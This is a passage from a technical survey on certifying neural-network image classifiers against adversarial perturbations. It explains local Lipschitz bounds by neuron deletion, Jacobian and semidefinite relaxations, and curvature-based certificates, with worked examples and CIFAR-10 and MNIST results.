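BCP uses its intervals to narrow the set of features that reach the last layer, but the ball's radius is still multiplied by the full spectral norm of every earlier layer. In 2021, Huang and colleagues used the same kind of interval to reduce that growth. If a neuron's interval guarantees that its output is the same everywhere within ε of the image, the neuron can be left out when computing the norms of the layers on either side. They trained networks with the resulting local bound, so the weights could adapt to it.

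### Which rows and columns can go

If a ReLU neuron's input is at most zero throughout the ball, its output is zero for every image in the ball, even if the input varies. The row of the preceding weight matrix that computes this input therefore has no effect on how far the logits can move, and neither does the column of the next matrix that multiplies the neuron's output. Huang and colleagues delete both. The remaining neurons are the varying neurons.

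To see why the deletion is valid, compare any two images in the ball, and let d_k be the difference between their outputs after layer k and its ReLU. Every constant neuron has a zero in d_k. For a varying neuron, the entry is no larger than the difference between the neuron's two inputs, because ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The biases cancel. If Ŵ_k is the matrix W_k without the rows of layer k's constant neurons and the columns of the previous layer's constant neurons, then ‖d_k‖ ≤ ‖Ŵ_k‖·‖d_{k−1}‖. Chaining the K layers gives the local bound:

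L_local ≤ ‖Ŵ_K‖ · … · ‖Ŵ_2‖ · ‖Ŵ_1‖

The first matrix loses only rows, because every pixel can vary, and the last loses only columns, because every logit counts.

This product never exceeds the layer-product bound, because ‖Ŵ_k‖ ≤ ‖W_k‖ for every layer, image and ε. Suppose we take the vector that Ŵ_k stretches most and insert zeros where columns were deleted, which doesn't change its length. The full matrix W_k maps the padded vector to the same entries that Ŵ_k produced, plus one for each deleted row, and these extra entries cannot make the output shorter.

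Deletion tightens the bound only in some regions. For example, the absolute value, written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has a layer product of 2. Within 0.5 of x = 1, the second neuron's input is always negative, so deleting that neuron reduces the product to 1, the exact Lipschitz constant there. Within 0.5 of x = 0, either neuron can be active, so neither can be deleted and the bound stays at 2. LipLT gives a bound of 1 in both regions.

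### A three-layer example

Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network. Its first two weight matrices each multiply the three coordinates by 3, 2 and 1, and the last layer adds the three results. The activation is a clipped ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. The spectral norms are 3, 3 and √3, so the layer-product bound is 9√3, or about 15.6.

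The input is (1, −1, 0) and ε is 0.1. The intervals are:

| Stage | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first matrix | [2.7, 3.3] | [−2.2, −1.8] | [−0.1, 0.1] |
| After the first activation | 1 | 0 | [0, 0.1] |
| After the second matrix | 3 | 0 | [0, 0.1] |
| After the second activation | 1 | 0 | [0, 0.1] |

Inside the ball, only the third neuron in each hidden layer varies. Deleting the other two leaves a single 1 in every matrix, so the local bound is 1·1·1 = 1. This bound is exact because the output there is 1 plus the larger of zero and the third coordinate.

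Most of the reduction comes from clipping. With an ordinary ReLU, the first neuron's output would range from 2.7 to 3.3, so only the second neuron could be deleted. The reduced norms would be 3, 3 and √2, which multiply to about 12.7.

The bound also changes in jumps as ε grows. It stays at 1 up to ε = 2/3, where the lower end of the first neuron's interval reaches the clipping threshold of 1. Just beyond that, the neuron counts as varying in the first layer and the bound becomes 3, although the true constant over the ball is still 1.

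### Why always-active neurons stay in the product

A ReLU whose input is positive throughout the ball passes that input on unchanged, so it is linear there. This suggests merging the weight matrices on either side of it, as LipLT does with the linear half of each ReLU, because the norm of a product can be much smaller than the product of the norms.

Huang and colleagues considered this and decided against it, because most layers mix always-active neurons with varying ones. Let W be the matrix before such a layer and G the matrix after it. Write W_A for the rows of W that feed the always-active neurons, G_A for the columns of G that read them, and W_V and G_V for the same parts at the varying neurons. Merging gives the bound

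‖G_A·W_A‖ + ‖G_V‖·‖W_V‖

Suppose W is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, G is the row (1, 1), and there is one neuron of each kind. The merged bound is 1 + 1 = 2, while deletion alone gives √2, which is exact if the varying neuron can be active. The global bound is also √2, so merging gives a looser bound than using no local information.

Each further ReLU layer doubles the number of terms, to four in a three-layer network and 128 in one with eight linear layers. LipLT also has many terms, but it averages them, so its result cannot exceed the largest term, whereas here the terms are summed in full. Merging would do better if nearly all neurons were always active and consecutive layers stretched different directions. One could compute both bounds and keep the smaller, but computing 128 terms per image would be impractical in training.

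### Clipped activations and the sparsity loss

A ReLU is flat only below zero. Huang and colleagues use a clipped version, ReLUθ, that is also flat above a threshold θ learned separately for each neuron. A neuron is constant if its interval lies entirely at or below 0 or entirely at or above θ. Clipping never makes the slope steeper, so the global bound remains valid.

They treat MaxMin, another name for the MinMax activation in GloRo's networks, similarly. Neither of its two outputs has a flat region, so the clipped version caps the larger output at a learned threshold a and keeps the smaller at or above a learned threshold b. The larger output is then constant if at least one input stays above a, and the smaller is constant if at least one input stays below b. Each constant output removes a column from the next matrix. The preceding matrix generally keeps both rows unless both outputs are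 constant, since either input can affect either output.

A sparsity loss encourages more neurons to become constant. For a ReLUθ neuron with the interval [l, u], it adds

max(0, u) + λ_θ·max(0, θ − l)

to the training loss, multiplied by a small coefficient. The first term is zero when the neuron is constant at 0, and the second when it is constant at θ. Since both cannot hold at once, the weight λ_θ matters. Take θ = 1 and three intervals of width 0.2:

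| Interval | State | Loss with λ_θ = 1 | Loss with λ_θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.2, 0] | Constant at 0 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| [0.4, 0.6] | Varying | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| [1, 1.2] | Constant at 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With equal weights, the loss only penalises wider intervals and higher thresholds, so it does not distinguish constant neurons from varying ones. With λ_θ = 0.1, it favours neurons that are constant at zero. Huang and colleagues used this value and report that reducing the weight improved performance.

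The sparsity loss had a small effect. On Tiny-ImageNet, certified accuracy was 19.9% without it, 20.7% with a coefficient of 0.01, and 19.8% with a coefficient of 0.1, which constrained the network too much. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were trained without it.

### Deletion and row differences in the last layer

The simplest way to train with the local bound is to put L_local into the worst-case logits and add √2·ε·L_local to every rival. This again bounds the whole logit vector when only differences matter. Combining deletion with row differences gives a tighter pair bound:

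L_yi = ‖ŵ_y − ŵ_i‖ · ‖Ŵ_{K−1}‖ · … · ‖Ŵ_1‖

where ŵ_y and ŵ_i are the last-layer rows without the entries for constant features.

The two refinements remove different parts of the bound, as the three-class example with rows (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0) shows. If the first feature is constant, deleting its column reduces the spectral norm of the last layer from 3.46 to 1.41 but leaves the row distances unchanged, because the shared entries of 2 cancel when the rows are subtracted. If the second feature is constant instead, deleting its column leaves the spectral norm at 3.46 but reduces all the row distances to zero. Zero is correct here because the first feature moves every logit equally and so cannot change the prediction.

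BCP already accounted for constant features at the last layer. In its search for the smallest logit gap, a constant feature has an interval of width zero, so it cannot reduce the gap. The box can also stop a varying feature from moving in the direction that would close the gap. Huang and colleagues keep this search but replace the ball's radius with ε times the product of the reduced norms. They call the version with BCP's loss Local-Lip-B. A second version, Local-Lip-G, adds GloRo's extra logit but still uses the box to compute it, so its improvement over GloRo does not come only from removing neurons.

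The algorithm first computes all the intervals, still using the global norms, then decides which neurons are constant, and then computes the reduced norms. It could instead work layer by layer and use each reduced radius to narrow the next layer's intervals, which might prove more neurons constant.

### Certified accuracy with local training

On CIFAR-10, the main network had six convolutional and two fully connected layers. The table gives percentages at ε = 36/255.

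| Activation | Method | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | BCP | 65.7 | 60.8 | 51.3 |
| ReLUθ | Local training, BCP loss | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 |
| ReLU | GloRo | 70.7 | 63.8 | 49.3 |
| ReLUθ | Local training, GloRo loss | 76.4 | 69.2 | 51.3 |
| MaxMin | GloRo | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| Clipped MaxMin | Local training, BCP loss | 77.4 | 70.4 | 60.7 |

Local training improved all three figures in each pairing. Clean accuracy rose by five points or more in the ReLU networks. Results were similar for the smaller four-convolution network with BCP's loss, where certified accuracy rose from 50.0% to 53.5%. With GloRo's loss, that network's certified accuracy rose by only 0.7 points.

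Huang and colleagues report the best of three runs. The three runs behind the 54.3% result averaged 53.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.60, so the lead over BCP is larger than the variation between runs. Longer training may account for part of that lead. Huang and colleagues trained the local network for 800 passes through the data, with a target radius of 0.155, while the BCP settings they reuse in another experiment specify 200 passes.

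The MaxMin comparison is less certain. The 2.3-point lead over GloRo shrinks to 0.7 points when measured against the 60.0% that GloRo's software documentation lists for the same architecture. A network with orthogonal layers had already reached 59.2%. The two MaxMin networks in the table also used different losses, and the paper doesn't report how much either result varies across seeds. CRM and the Linear ResNet have since exceeded all these figures with global bounds.

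On MNIST, local training with GloRo's loss certified 55.8% of images at ε = 1.58, compared with 50.1% for GloRo with a ReLU network. With MinMax activations, GloRo had reached 62.8% using only a global bound, so the choice of activation mattered more than local information on this dataset.

The gains on Tiny-ImageNet were small. With ReLU and BCP's loss, certified accuracy rose from 20.0% to 20.7%. The average over three runs was 20.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the improvement is probably real but only about half a point. Without the sparsity loss, certified accuracy did not improve. With GloRo's loss, it stayed at 13.2%, even though the locally trained network had two more layers. With MaxMin, it rose from 22.4% to 23.4%. BCP's box had also tightened the worst-case logits least on this dataset, perhaps because intervals widen with depth and fewer neurons stay provably constant.

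### Applying the bound after training or during it

A local bound can certify more images with a finished network, and it can also change the network that training produces. Huang and colleagues tested the first effect by applying their bound to a network already trained with BCP. Certified accuracy rose by half a point, from 51.3% to 51.8%, compared with a gain of three points from training with the bound.

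So little changed because of the size of the bounds. The table lists them for CIFAR-10 networks with six convolutional layers, with the local bound averaged over images. The adversarial training used the PGD attack.

| Training | Global bound | Local bound | PGD (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.52 billion | 481 million | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 22,700 | 18,500 | 70.8 | 0.0 |
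| BCP | 11.35 | 11.08 | 60.8 | 51.3 |
| Local | 7.89 | 6.68 | 64.8 | 54.3 |

Deletion reduced the bound by 2.4% in the BCP network and by 15% in the locally trained network. The 15% reduction makes the radius of a whole-network certificate about 18% larger, so an image with a global radius between about 0.12 and 0.14 could gain a certificate at 36/255.

The ratio within one network is more informative than the drop from 11.35 to 7.89 between networks, which could come from smaller logits. Deletion also isn't enough for the ordinarily trained network in the first row, where it reduced a bound of more than a billion by only a factor of three. The adversarially trained network resisted the attack better than the certified networks, but its bound was thousands of times too large to be useful.

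The locally trained network certified 51.0% of test images with its global bound alone. Computing a local bound for individual images at test time raised this by 3.3 points to 54.3%. The same computation added only half a point for the BCP network, so the extra certificates require both local training and a local bound at test time.

Clean accuracy, by contrast, does not depend on any certificate. A user could skip the local computation at test time and still have a network that classified 70.7% of unaltered images correctly and certified 51.0%, compared with 65.7% and 51.3% for BCP. This result is more useful where each certificate has to be fast. The experiment does not show how much of the five-point gain in clean accuracy comes from local bounds, because the clipped activation (ReLUθ) and the longer training also differed. Training a network with ReLUθ for the same 800 passes, but on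 the global norms, would isolate the effect of the local bounds.

#### Which neurons training removed

Huang and colleagues report that they could delete more than 45% of the rows and columns. As expected, ordinary networks had the largest share of varying neurons. Surprisingly, the locally trained network had more varying neurons than the BCP network, although its local bound was tighter relative to the global one. Huang and colleagues infer that training removed the rows and columns that contribute most to the norms and left the others to support accurate classification.

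The mathematics supports the idea that which neurons are removed matters more than how many. Let v be the unit vector that W stretches most, and let s be the share of its squared length that lies in the entries for the deleted columns. The remaining matrix then has norm at least √(1 − s)·‖W‖, so deleting even half the columns barely reduces the norm if v has only small entries there.

Even so, the overall reduction was a modest 15% over eight layers, or about 2% per layer. Removing v's largest entries may not lower the norm much if W stretches another direction almost as strongly, because that direction then sets the norm. If W is orthogonal, for example, deleting columns leaves the norm at 1 as long as at least one column remains.

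### The cost of a separate norm for every image

Each image has its own set of constant neurons, so each image needs its own power iteration at every layer. With the six-convolution network, one pass of local training through the CIFAR-10 training data took 69.8 seconds, compared with 26.0 for BCP and 6.5 for GloRo on the same kind of graphics card. At that rate, 800 passes take about 15.5 hours. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the interval calculation already takes most of the time, local training took 398.8 seconds per pass and BCP took 343.5.

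These times depend on running very few rounds of power iteration. This is easy with a global norm, because each training step can start from the previous step's vector. A local norm needs a separate starting vector for every image and layer, and training returns to each image only once per pass. With batches of 256, the weights change about 195 times between visits.

Huang and colleagues compared saved vectors with random ones. The random-start networks in the first section's table certified 0.5% of images when trained with two rounds, 46.0% with five, and 51.6% with ten. With saved vectors, a network trained with only two rounds certified 54.3%.

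Saving the vectors for each image takes a lot of memory, whereas a global method stores a single set for the whole dataset. For this network, the vectors for one image contain about 114,000 numbers, so the 50,000 training images need 5.7 billion, or about 11 gigabytes at two bytes each. The Tiny-ImageNet network needs about 930,000 numbers per image, or 186 gigabytes for 100,000 images. Huang and colleagues point out that low precision is enough, since the vectors are only starting points, and suggest compressing them or training a second network to predict them.

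#### Certifying the test images

At test time the norms have to be accurate, so power iteration must run until it converges, as *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) notes. Huang and colleagues stopped when the vector changed by less than 0.001 in a round. On average, this took 137 rounds for the second-last layer, which is fully connected, and between 355 and 928 rounds for each of the six convolutional layers. Each round passes a vector forward and backward through the layer, so bounding one image takes roughly as much computation as classifying 1,400 images.

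The local bound is unnecessary for most images, because at a given ε either the global bound already certifies them or an attack finds an adversarial example, which rules out a valid certificate. On CIFAR-10, the global bound certified 51.0% of the images, and a further 35.2% were misclassified before or after a PGD attack. That left 1,380 of the 10,000 test images (13.8%). Judging by the final certified accuracy of 54.3%, the local bound certified about a quarter of these.

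Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set with this method took about seven minutes. Huang and colleagues compared this with alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier that analyses a trained network in detail. On a similar network, trained to make its ReLUs easier to verify, alpha-beta-CROWN needed about 150 hours of GPU time and certified 51.1% of the images. GloRo does the same task in less than a second using stored bounds.

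### Norm estimates that are too low

Power iteration approaches each norm from below, so the local bound is a proven upper bound only in the limit. Huang and colleagues' stopping rule makes a large error unlikely but does not rule one out. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 3 and 2, and the current vector points almost exactly in the second singular direction, with a component of 0.0001 in the first. The next round changes the vector by about 0.0001, which is below the cutoff, so the iteration stops and returns 2 instead of 3. This makes the certified radius 50% too large.

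An incorrect norm can invalidate most certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* describes a bug in the power iteration of GloRo's published software, which mishandled layers with very small weights. The paper demonstrates the bug on an ordinary MNIST network by repeatedly halving one layer's weights and doubling the next layer's, which leaves the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. GloRo then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58, but an attack found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

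Gram iteration avoids the problem by approaching the norm from above. It replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the singular values, and repeats this n times. It then takes the Frobenius norm of the result (the square root of the sum of all squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and undoes the squaring by taking the 2ⁿ-th root. For the matrix that multiplies three coordinates by 3, 2 and 1, the two methods close in on the true norm of 3 from opposite sides:

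| Rounds | Power iteration from (1, 1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.16 | 3.74 |
| 1 | 2.85 | 3.15 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3.01 |

For a global bound, this safety reduces certified accuracy very little. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the verified program certified 95.74% of images at ε = 0.3, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's program. But the verified program calculates with exact fractions, which took hours for a CIFAR-10 network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) runs Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, tracks the rounding error, and proves that the result never falls below the true norm. This is orders of magnitude faster and has to be done only once per model.

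A local bound would need this computation for every image, which is feasible for fully connected layers. In the second-last layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which has 4,096 inputs and 512 outputs, 12 rounds of Gram iteration take about 2.5 billion multiplications, compared with 0.6 billion for 137 rounds of power iteration. Convolutions are harder, because the full matrix of the second convolution has over a billion entries. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) describes a version of Gram iteration for convolutions that wrap around the edges of the image. Such methods rely on a convolution applying the same weights at every position. This is no longer true once individual neurons are deleted, so a method that quickly bounds the full convolution cannot be applied to the reduced one.

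The correction that Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed in 2018 still applies here, since it only requires multiplying vectors by the matrix and its transpose. With 128 random starting vectors, the chance of underestimating a given norm is below one in a trillion. The 1,380 images left after screening need about 11,000 norms, so the chance of underestimating any of them would be around one in a hundred million. However, the power iteration would take up to 128 times as much computation.

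## Finer local bounds: Jacobian relaxations, semidefinite programs and curvature

Deleting neurons that are constant over a small ball uses only part of the information about how the network behaves there. The bound is still a product of norms over the remaining neurons, so it ignores how the layers interact. Methods that need more computation bound the slope of the whole network over the ball. Almost all of them analyse networks that are already trained, because the calculation has to be repeated for every image.

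To get a local pair bound for Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate, one has to bound the length of the gradient of the gap z_y − z_i at every point of a ball of radius R. Hein and Andriushchenko did so for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient is a sum with one term per hidden neuron:

∇(z_y − z_i) = Σ over r of (w_yr − w_ir) · σ′(u_r·x) · u_r

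Here u_r is the weight row of hidden neuron r, and σ′ is the slope of its activation function. Inside the ball, u_r·x changes by at most R‖u_r‖, which limits each slope. In a deeper network, the slopes of one layer multiply those of the next, and their limits interact. Hein and Andriushchenko's training method penalized the gradient differences only at the training images, not throughout the ball.

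### Exact local constants

The exact Lipschitz constant can be hard to compute even on a small ball. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number leaves the same neurons active, so every gradient that occurs anywhere also occurs arbitrarily close to the all-zero input. The local constant around that input therefore equals the global one, however small the ball. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* that even a good approximation is intractable in the worst case.

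They also gave an exact algorithm, based on integer programming, for ℓ1 distance (the sum of the pixel changes) and ℓ∞ distance (the largest pixel change). The program has a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that could be active or inactive in the ball, and each additional variable can double the number of cases. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, found that exact methods worked on tiny networks but failed on slightly larger ones.

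Searching over activation patterns is hard even when the result is only an upper bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) tested SeqLip, which searches for the worst pattern in one pair of neighbouring layers at a time. SeqLip took half a second on a network with five layers of 10 neurons each, but did not finish within ten minutes when each layer had 20 neurons.

### Bounding the Jacobian over a ball

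The Jacobian is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. A ReLU network has finitely many Jacobians, one for each pattern of active neurons, and a local bound must cover every pattern that occurs in the ball. RecurJac (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2019) recursively works through the layers to find an interval for each entry of the Jacobian. Shi and colleagues replaced the intervals with linear functions, which preserve more of the relationship between the entries.

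A small network shows the difference. Its input is a single number x, and its first layer computes a = ReLU(2x) and b = ReLU(5 − x). With p = a + b, the gap between the two logits is p + 2·ReLU(p − 5).

Within 1 of x = 0, a lies between 0 and 2, b between 4 and 6, and p between 4 and 8. The neuron b is always active. The other two might be active or inactive, as far as these intervals show. Let s be the slope of the first ReLU, which is 0 or 1, and let c be the slope of the gap with respect to p, which lies between 1 and 3. The slope of the gap with respect to x is then

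c·(2s − 1) = 2sc − c

Plain interval arithmetic, applied backward from the gap as in a gradient calculation, puts 2sc between 0 and 6 and c between 1 and 3. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives a slope between −3 and 5, so the bound is 5. This is too large because it takes c to be 3 in the first term and 1 in the second.

A linear relaxation keeps c as a variable. Since s is between 0 and 1, sc lies between 0 and c. The slope therefore lies between −c and c, which gives a bound of 3. The bound is exact because the gap equals 5 + 3|x| near zero.

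Branching removes the same error by considering the two states of a neuron separately. If the first ReLU is active, the slope is c, and if it is inactive, the slope is −c, so both cases give a bound of 3. Each split can double the number of cases, but the search can stop at any time and return the largest bound among the cases that remain. Shi and colleagues combined branching with their linear relaxations. Their method gave bounds comparable to exact ones on tiny networks and handled practical networks that earlier methods could not. *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) describes these bounds as nearly as tight as those from integer programming.

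Shi and colleagues compute ℓ∞ constants, which suit their method because it bounds the sum of the absolute slopes. If every pixel may change by up to ε, the gap changes by at most ε times that sum. RecurJac also covers Euclidean distance, where the length of the gradient replaces the sum. For n pixel values, the sum can be up to √n times the length, so ℓ∞ and Euclidean constants are not comparable. Both papers apply their bounds to already trained networks.

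### Semidefinite programs with local slope limits

For Euclidean distance, the tightest scalable bounds come from semidefinite programming, which searches for numbers that keep a matrix free of negative eigenvalues. The approach compares two inputs and follows the differences between them through the network. If a neuron's slope always lies between α and β, the change v in its input and the change q in its output satisfy

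(q − αv)·(q − βv) ≤ 0

Suppose we multiply each of these products by a weight λ ≥ 0, add them all to ‖Δx‖², and subtract F·‖Δz‖², where Δx and Δz are the changes in the input and the logits. The weighted products are all zero or negative, so if the weights and F make the total never negative, ‖Δx‖² is at least F·‖Δz‖². The Lipschitz constant is then at most 1/√F.

The absolute value, written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows what this gains. Let t be the change in x, and let p and q be the changes in the outputs of the two neurons. ReLU slopes lie between 0 and 1, so p(p − t) ≤ 0 and q(q + t) ≤ 0. With both weights equal to 2 and F = 1, the total is

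t² + 2p(p − t) + 2q(q + t) − (p + q)² = (t − p + q)²

A square is never negative, so the bound is 1, which is exact. The layer product gives 2.

LipSDP (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) chooses the weights of all the neurons at once and uses the global slope limits. A small ball allows narrower limits. A ReLU that is active throughout the ball has α = β = 1, and one that is inactive throughout has α = β = 0. The slope of tanh ranges between 0 and 1 globally, but only between 0.07 and 0.42 if the neuron's input stays between 1 and 2. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrowing the limits never makes the best semidefinite bound larger.

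#### Solving one layer at a time

ECLipsE-Gen-Local splits the large program into a sequence of small ones. After each layer k, it stores a matrix M_k such that any change Δz_k in that layer's outputs satisfies

Δz_kᵀ · M_k · Δz_k ≤ ‖Δx‖²

The matrix describes an ellipsoid that contains every possible change, whereas the layer product describes a ball, with the same radius in every direction. The next layer then takes three steps:

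1. For each neuron, with weight row w, the ellipsoid limits the change in its input to √(w·M_k⁻¹·wᵀ) times the change in the image. The radius of the ball around the image thus gives an interval for the neuron.
2. The interval gives the neuron's local slope limits.
3. A small semidefinite program chooses the weights λ for the layer, and these determine the next matrix.

The most accurate version, Acc, allows a different λ for each neuron. Fast uses one λ per layer, and CF replaces the semidefinite program with a formula.

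The table gives Euclidean bounds for random ReLU networks with five inputs, two outputs and 40 neurons per layer. The local bounds hold within a radius of 1. AAO is Combettes and Pesquet's average over groupings of layers, which LipLT computes by recursion.

| Layers | Layer product | AAO | LipSDP (global) | Acc (local) | CF (local) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.3 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
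| 10 | 81.7 | 11.0 | 1.95 | 2.07 | 7.8 |
| 15 | 1,209 | 56.8 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 31.8 |
| 20 | 5,187 | over the time limit | 3.2 | 0.17 | 42.8 |

Semidefinite programming helps more as networks get deeper. Even without local information, LipSDP's bound is 2.4 times smaller than AAO's at five layers and 14.5 times smaller at 15.

Solving the layers separately can loosen a bound by more than local information tightens it. On 11 of the 20 small networks in the experiment, Acc's local bound was larger than LipSDP's global bound. LipSDP chooses all its weights jointly over the whole network, while Acc has to fix each layer's weights before it reaches most of the later layers.

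Splitting the program saves time on deeper networks. With 60 neurons per layer, LipSDP took 3.8 seconds for five layers and 417 seconds for 25, while Acc took 6 and 36 seconds. On the largest network, with 70 layers of 120 neurons, Acc took 24 minutes on a laptop, Fast about six minutes and CF 3.4 seconds.

#### How small the ball has to be

Xu and Sivaranjani then varied the radius on random networks with 128 neurons per layer and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. The length of the Jacobian at the centre is a lower bound on the local constant, so it shows how loose the upper bound still is. This length was 0.235 for the network with five layers and 0.00154 for the one with 30.

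| Radius | 5 layers, Acc | 5 layers, CF | 30 layers, Acc | 30 layers, CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.18 | 20.7 | 938,000 | 18.1 million |
| 1/5 | 1.61 | 15.2 | 84,700 | 12.0 million |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 11.5 | 0.0090 | 6.0 million |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 10.9 | 0.0021 | 2.7 million |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 10.3 | 0.0022 | 1.3 million |

On the 30-layer network, Acc's bound falls by a factor of more than nine million between radius 1/5 and radius 1/25. Narrower intervals fix the state of more neurons, which tightens the ellipsoid and narrows the intervals in the next layer, so the improvement compounds with depth. The slight rise at radius 1/625 is harmless because a bound for a larger ball also holds in any smaller ball inside it.

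CF never gets close to the true constant, even where the network is linear. To obtain a formula, it widens the slope limits of an always-active neuron from exactly 1 to the range between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues lost the same information by leaving always-active neurons in the product.

Results on random networks with five inputs are weak evidence about image classifiers. The only trained networks in the paper have three hidden layers of 128 neurons and classify MNIST digits. For the ordinarily trained one, Fast's bound at radius 1/2 was 78.711 at every image listed, so restricting inputs to the ball ruled out almost nothing. The bounds were between 54 and 59 at radius 1/32, and between about 14 and 21 at radius 1/256. The usual MNIST test radius of 1.58 is more than three times the largest radius tested.

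On a second network, trained with a penalty on its Jacobian, the average certified radius was 6.14 times larger with local bounds than with the layer product. Part of this gain must come from the semidefinite method rather than from locality, because the local bounds were not compared with a global semidefinite bound.

These are whole-network certificates with a local constant, but the last ellipsoid would also give a bound for each pair. If M is the matrix after the last hidden layer, then

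L_yi = √( (w_y − w_i) · M⁻¹ · (w_y − w_i)ᵀ )

When M is the identity matrix, this is the row distance. As with row distances, the bounds for all pairs can be computed from one small matrix, here W·M⁻¹·Wᵀ.

#### Why training does not use these bounds yet

Fast took 3.7 seconds per ball even for a network with five layers of 60 neurons. Training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 200 passes would need ten million such calculations, which would take more than a year on the same laptop. CF took 0.04 seconds per ball, which would cut the total to four and a half days, but its bounds were much looser.

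Image classifiers are also much wider. A convolution with 32 filters produces 32,768 outputs from a CIFAR-10 image, so its matrix M_k would have over a billion entries, and each image would need a separate matrix. The published method covers only fully connected networks, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutions, residual blocks and the use of local bounds in training to future work.

### Adding a curvature bound to the gradient

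Another method computes the gradient at the image and bounds how fast it can change, which avoids analysing the ball. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) calls the Lipschitz constant of the gradient the curvature constant. This constant is finite only for smooth activations such as tanh, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off.

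Let g be the logit gap at the image, G the length of the gap's gradient there, and C a bound on its curvature constant. After a move of length r, the gradient's length is at most G + Cr. The gap can therefore shrink by at most Gr + ½Cr², and it cannot reach zero before

½·C·r² + G·r − g = 0

The positive solution is the certified radius against that rival:

r = ( −G + √(G² + 2·C·g) ) / C

Suppose the gap is 2, the gradient at the image has length 1, the curvature bound is 6 and the global pair bound is 5. The ordinary certificate gives a radius of 2/5 = 0.4, and the curvature certificate gives (−1 + √25)/6 ≈ 0.67. The curvature radius is larger because the slope can rise from 1 to 5 over that distance and so averages at most 3, whereas the ordinary certificate uses a slope of 5 throughout.

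Entesari and colleagues derive the condition for the curvature certificate to be at least as good as the ordinary one: C ≤ 2(g − G·r₀)/r₀² for each rival, where r₀ is the ordinary radius. In the example, this limit is 2(2 − 0.4)/0.16 = 20. With a curvature bound of 40, the certified radius would be 0.29, below the ordinary 0.4.

The two bounds can also be combined, since the slope never exceeds the smaller of G + Cr and the global bound L. With C = 40, the slope could reach 5 at a distance of 0.1, where the gap has shrunk by at most 0.3. The remaining 1.7 takes at least another 0.34 to close, so the combined radius is 0.44, larger than either certificate gives alone.

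#### Computing and training with curvature

The curvature bound follows from the layers by the chain rule. If h applies g first and then f, the curvature constants satisfy

C_h ≤ L_f·C_g + C_f·L_g²

For two layers that each have Lipschitz constant 2 and curvature 1, this gives 2 + 4 = 6. With Lipschitz constants of 1, the curvatures add up to 2. In deep networks with larger Lipschitz constants, the bound grows roughly as the square of the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, so it is useful only if training keeps it small. Entesari and colleagues use LipLT for the Lipschitz constants in this recursion.

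Keeping one of the two compared points fixed at the image also tightens the bounds. For tanh at an input of 2, the steepest line from that point to any other point on the curve has a slope below 0.582, compared with a global Lipschitz constant of 1. This anchored constant depends on the image but holds over the whole space, so the certified radius is not limited by the radius of a ball.

A global curvature bound takes little enough computation to use in training. Adding each image's certified radius to the loss would take a lot of computation on large datasets, so Entesari and colleagues penalize one curvature bound for the whole network. They trained for 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10 and averaged the results of two runs. The table gives percentages for Euclidean distances. SLL is a residual design with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

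| Network and training | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 convolutions, CRM | 58.6 | 36.3 | 7.4 |
| 6 convolutions, curvature | 61.2 | 49.5 | 17.0 |
| 6 fully connected layers, CRM | 60.6 | 42.7 | 12.6 |
| 6 fully connected layers, curvature | 62.1 | 52.1 | 29.2 |
| SLL | 57.2 | 45.0 | 26.5 |
| SLL with curvature | 53.2 | 46.6 | 31.6 |

Curvature training gave better certificates in every pairing, especially at the larger radius. But the CRM baselines are much weaker than the ReLU network in the original CRM paper, which certified 64.2% at 36/255. The results show that curvature helps these networks, but not that a smooth network with a curvature certificate is the best choice. On a fully connected network trained with the penalty, the curvature certificate gave a larger radius than the Lipschitz certificate for every test image. This is also partly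 an effect of training, because the penalty acts on the curvature bound.

The same quadratic can prove that an attack exists. If the image moves a distance r directly against the gradient, the gap falls to at most g − Gr + ½Cr². With g = 0.1, G = 2 and C = 6, this bound reaches zero at r = 0.054. The certified radius is 0.047, so the distance to the decision boundary is between 0.047 and 0.054.

For one CIFAR-10 network that certified 47.16% of images at 36/255, such attack certificates proved that true robust accuracy was at most 49.74%. The ordinary PGD attack had already given a tighter upper bound of 48.46%, so the attack certificates did not narrow the range.

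### Replacing ReLUs with linear functions

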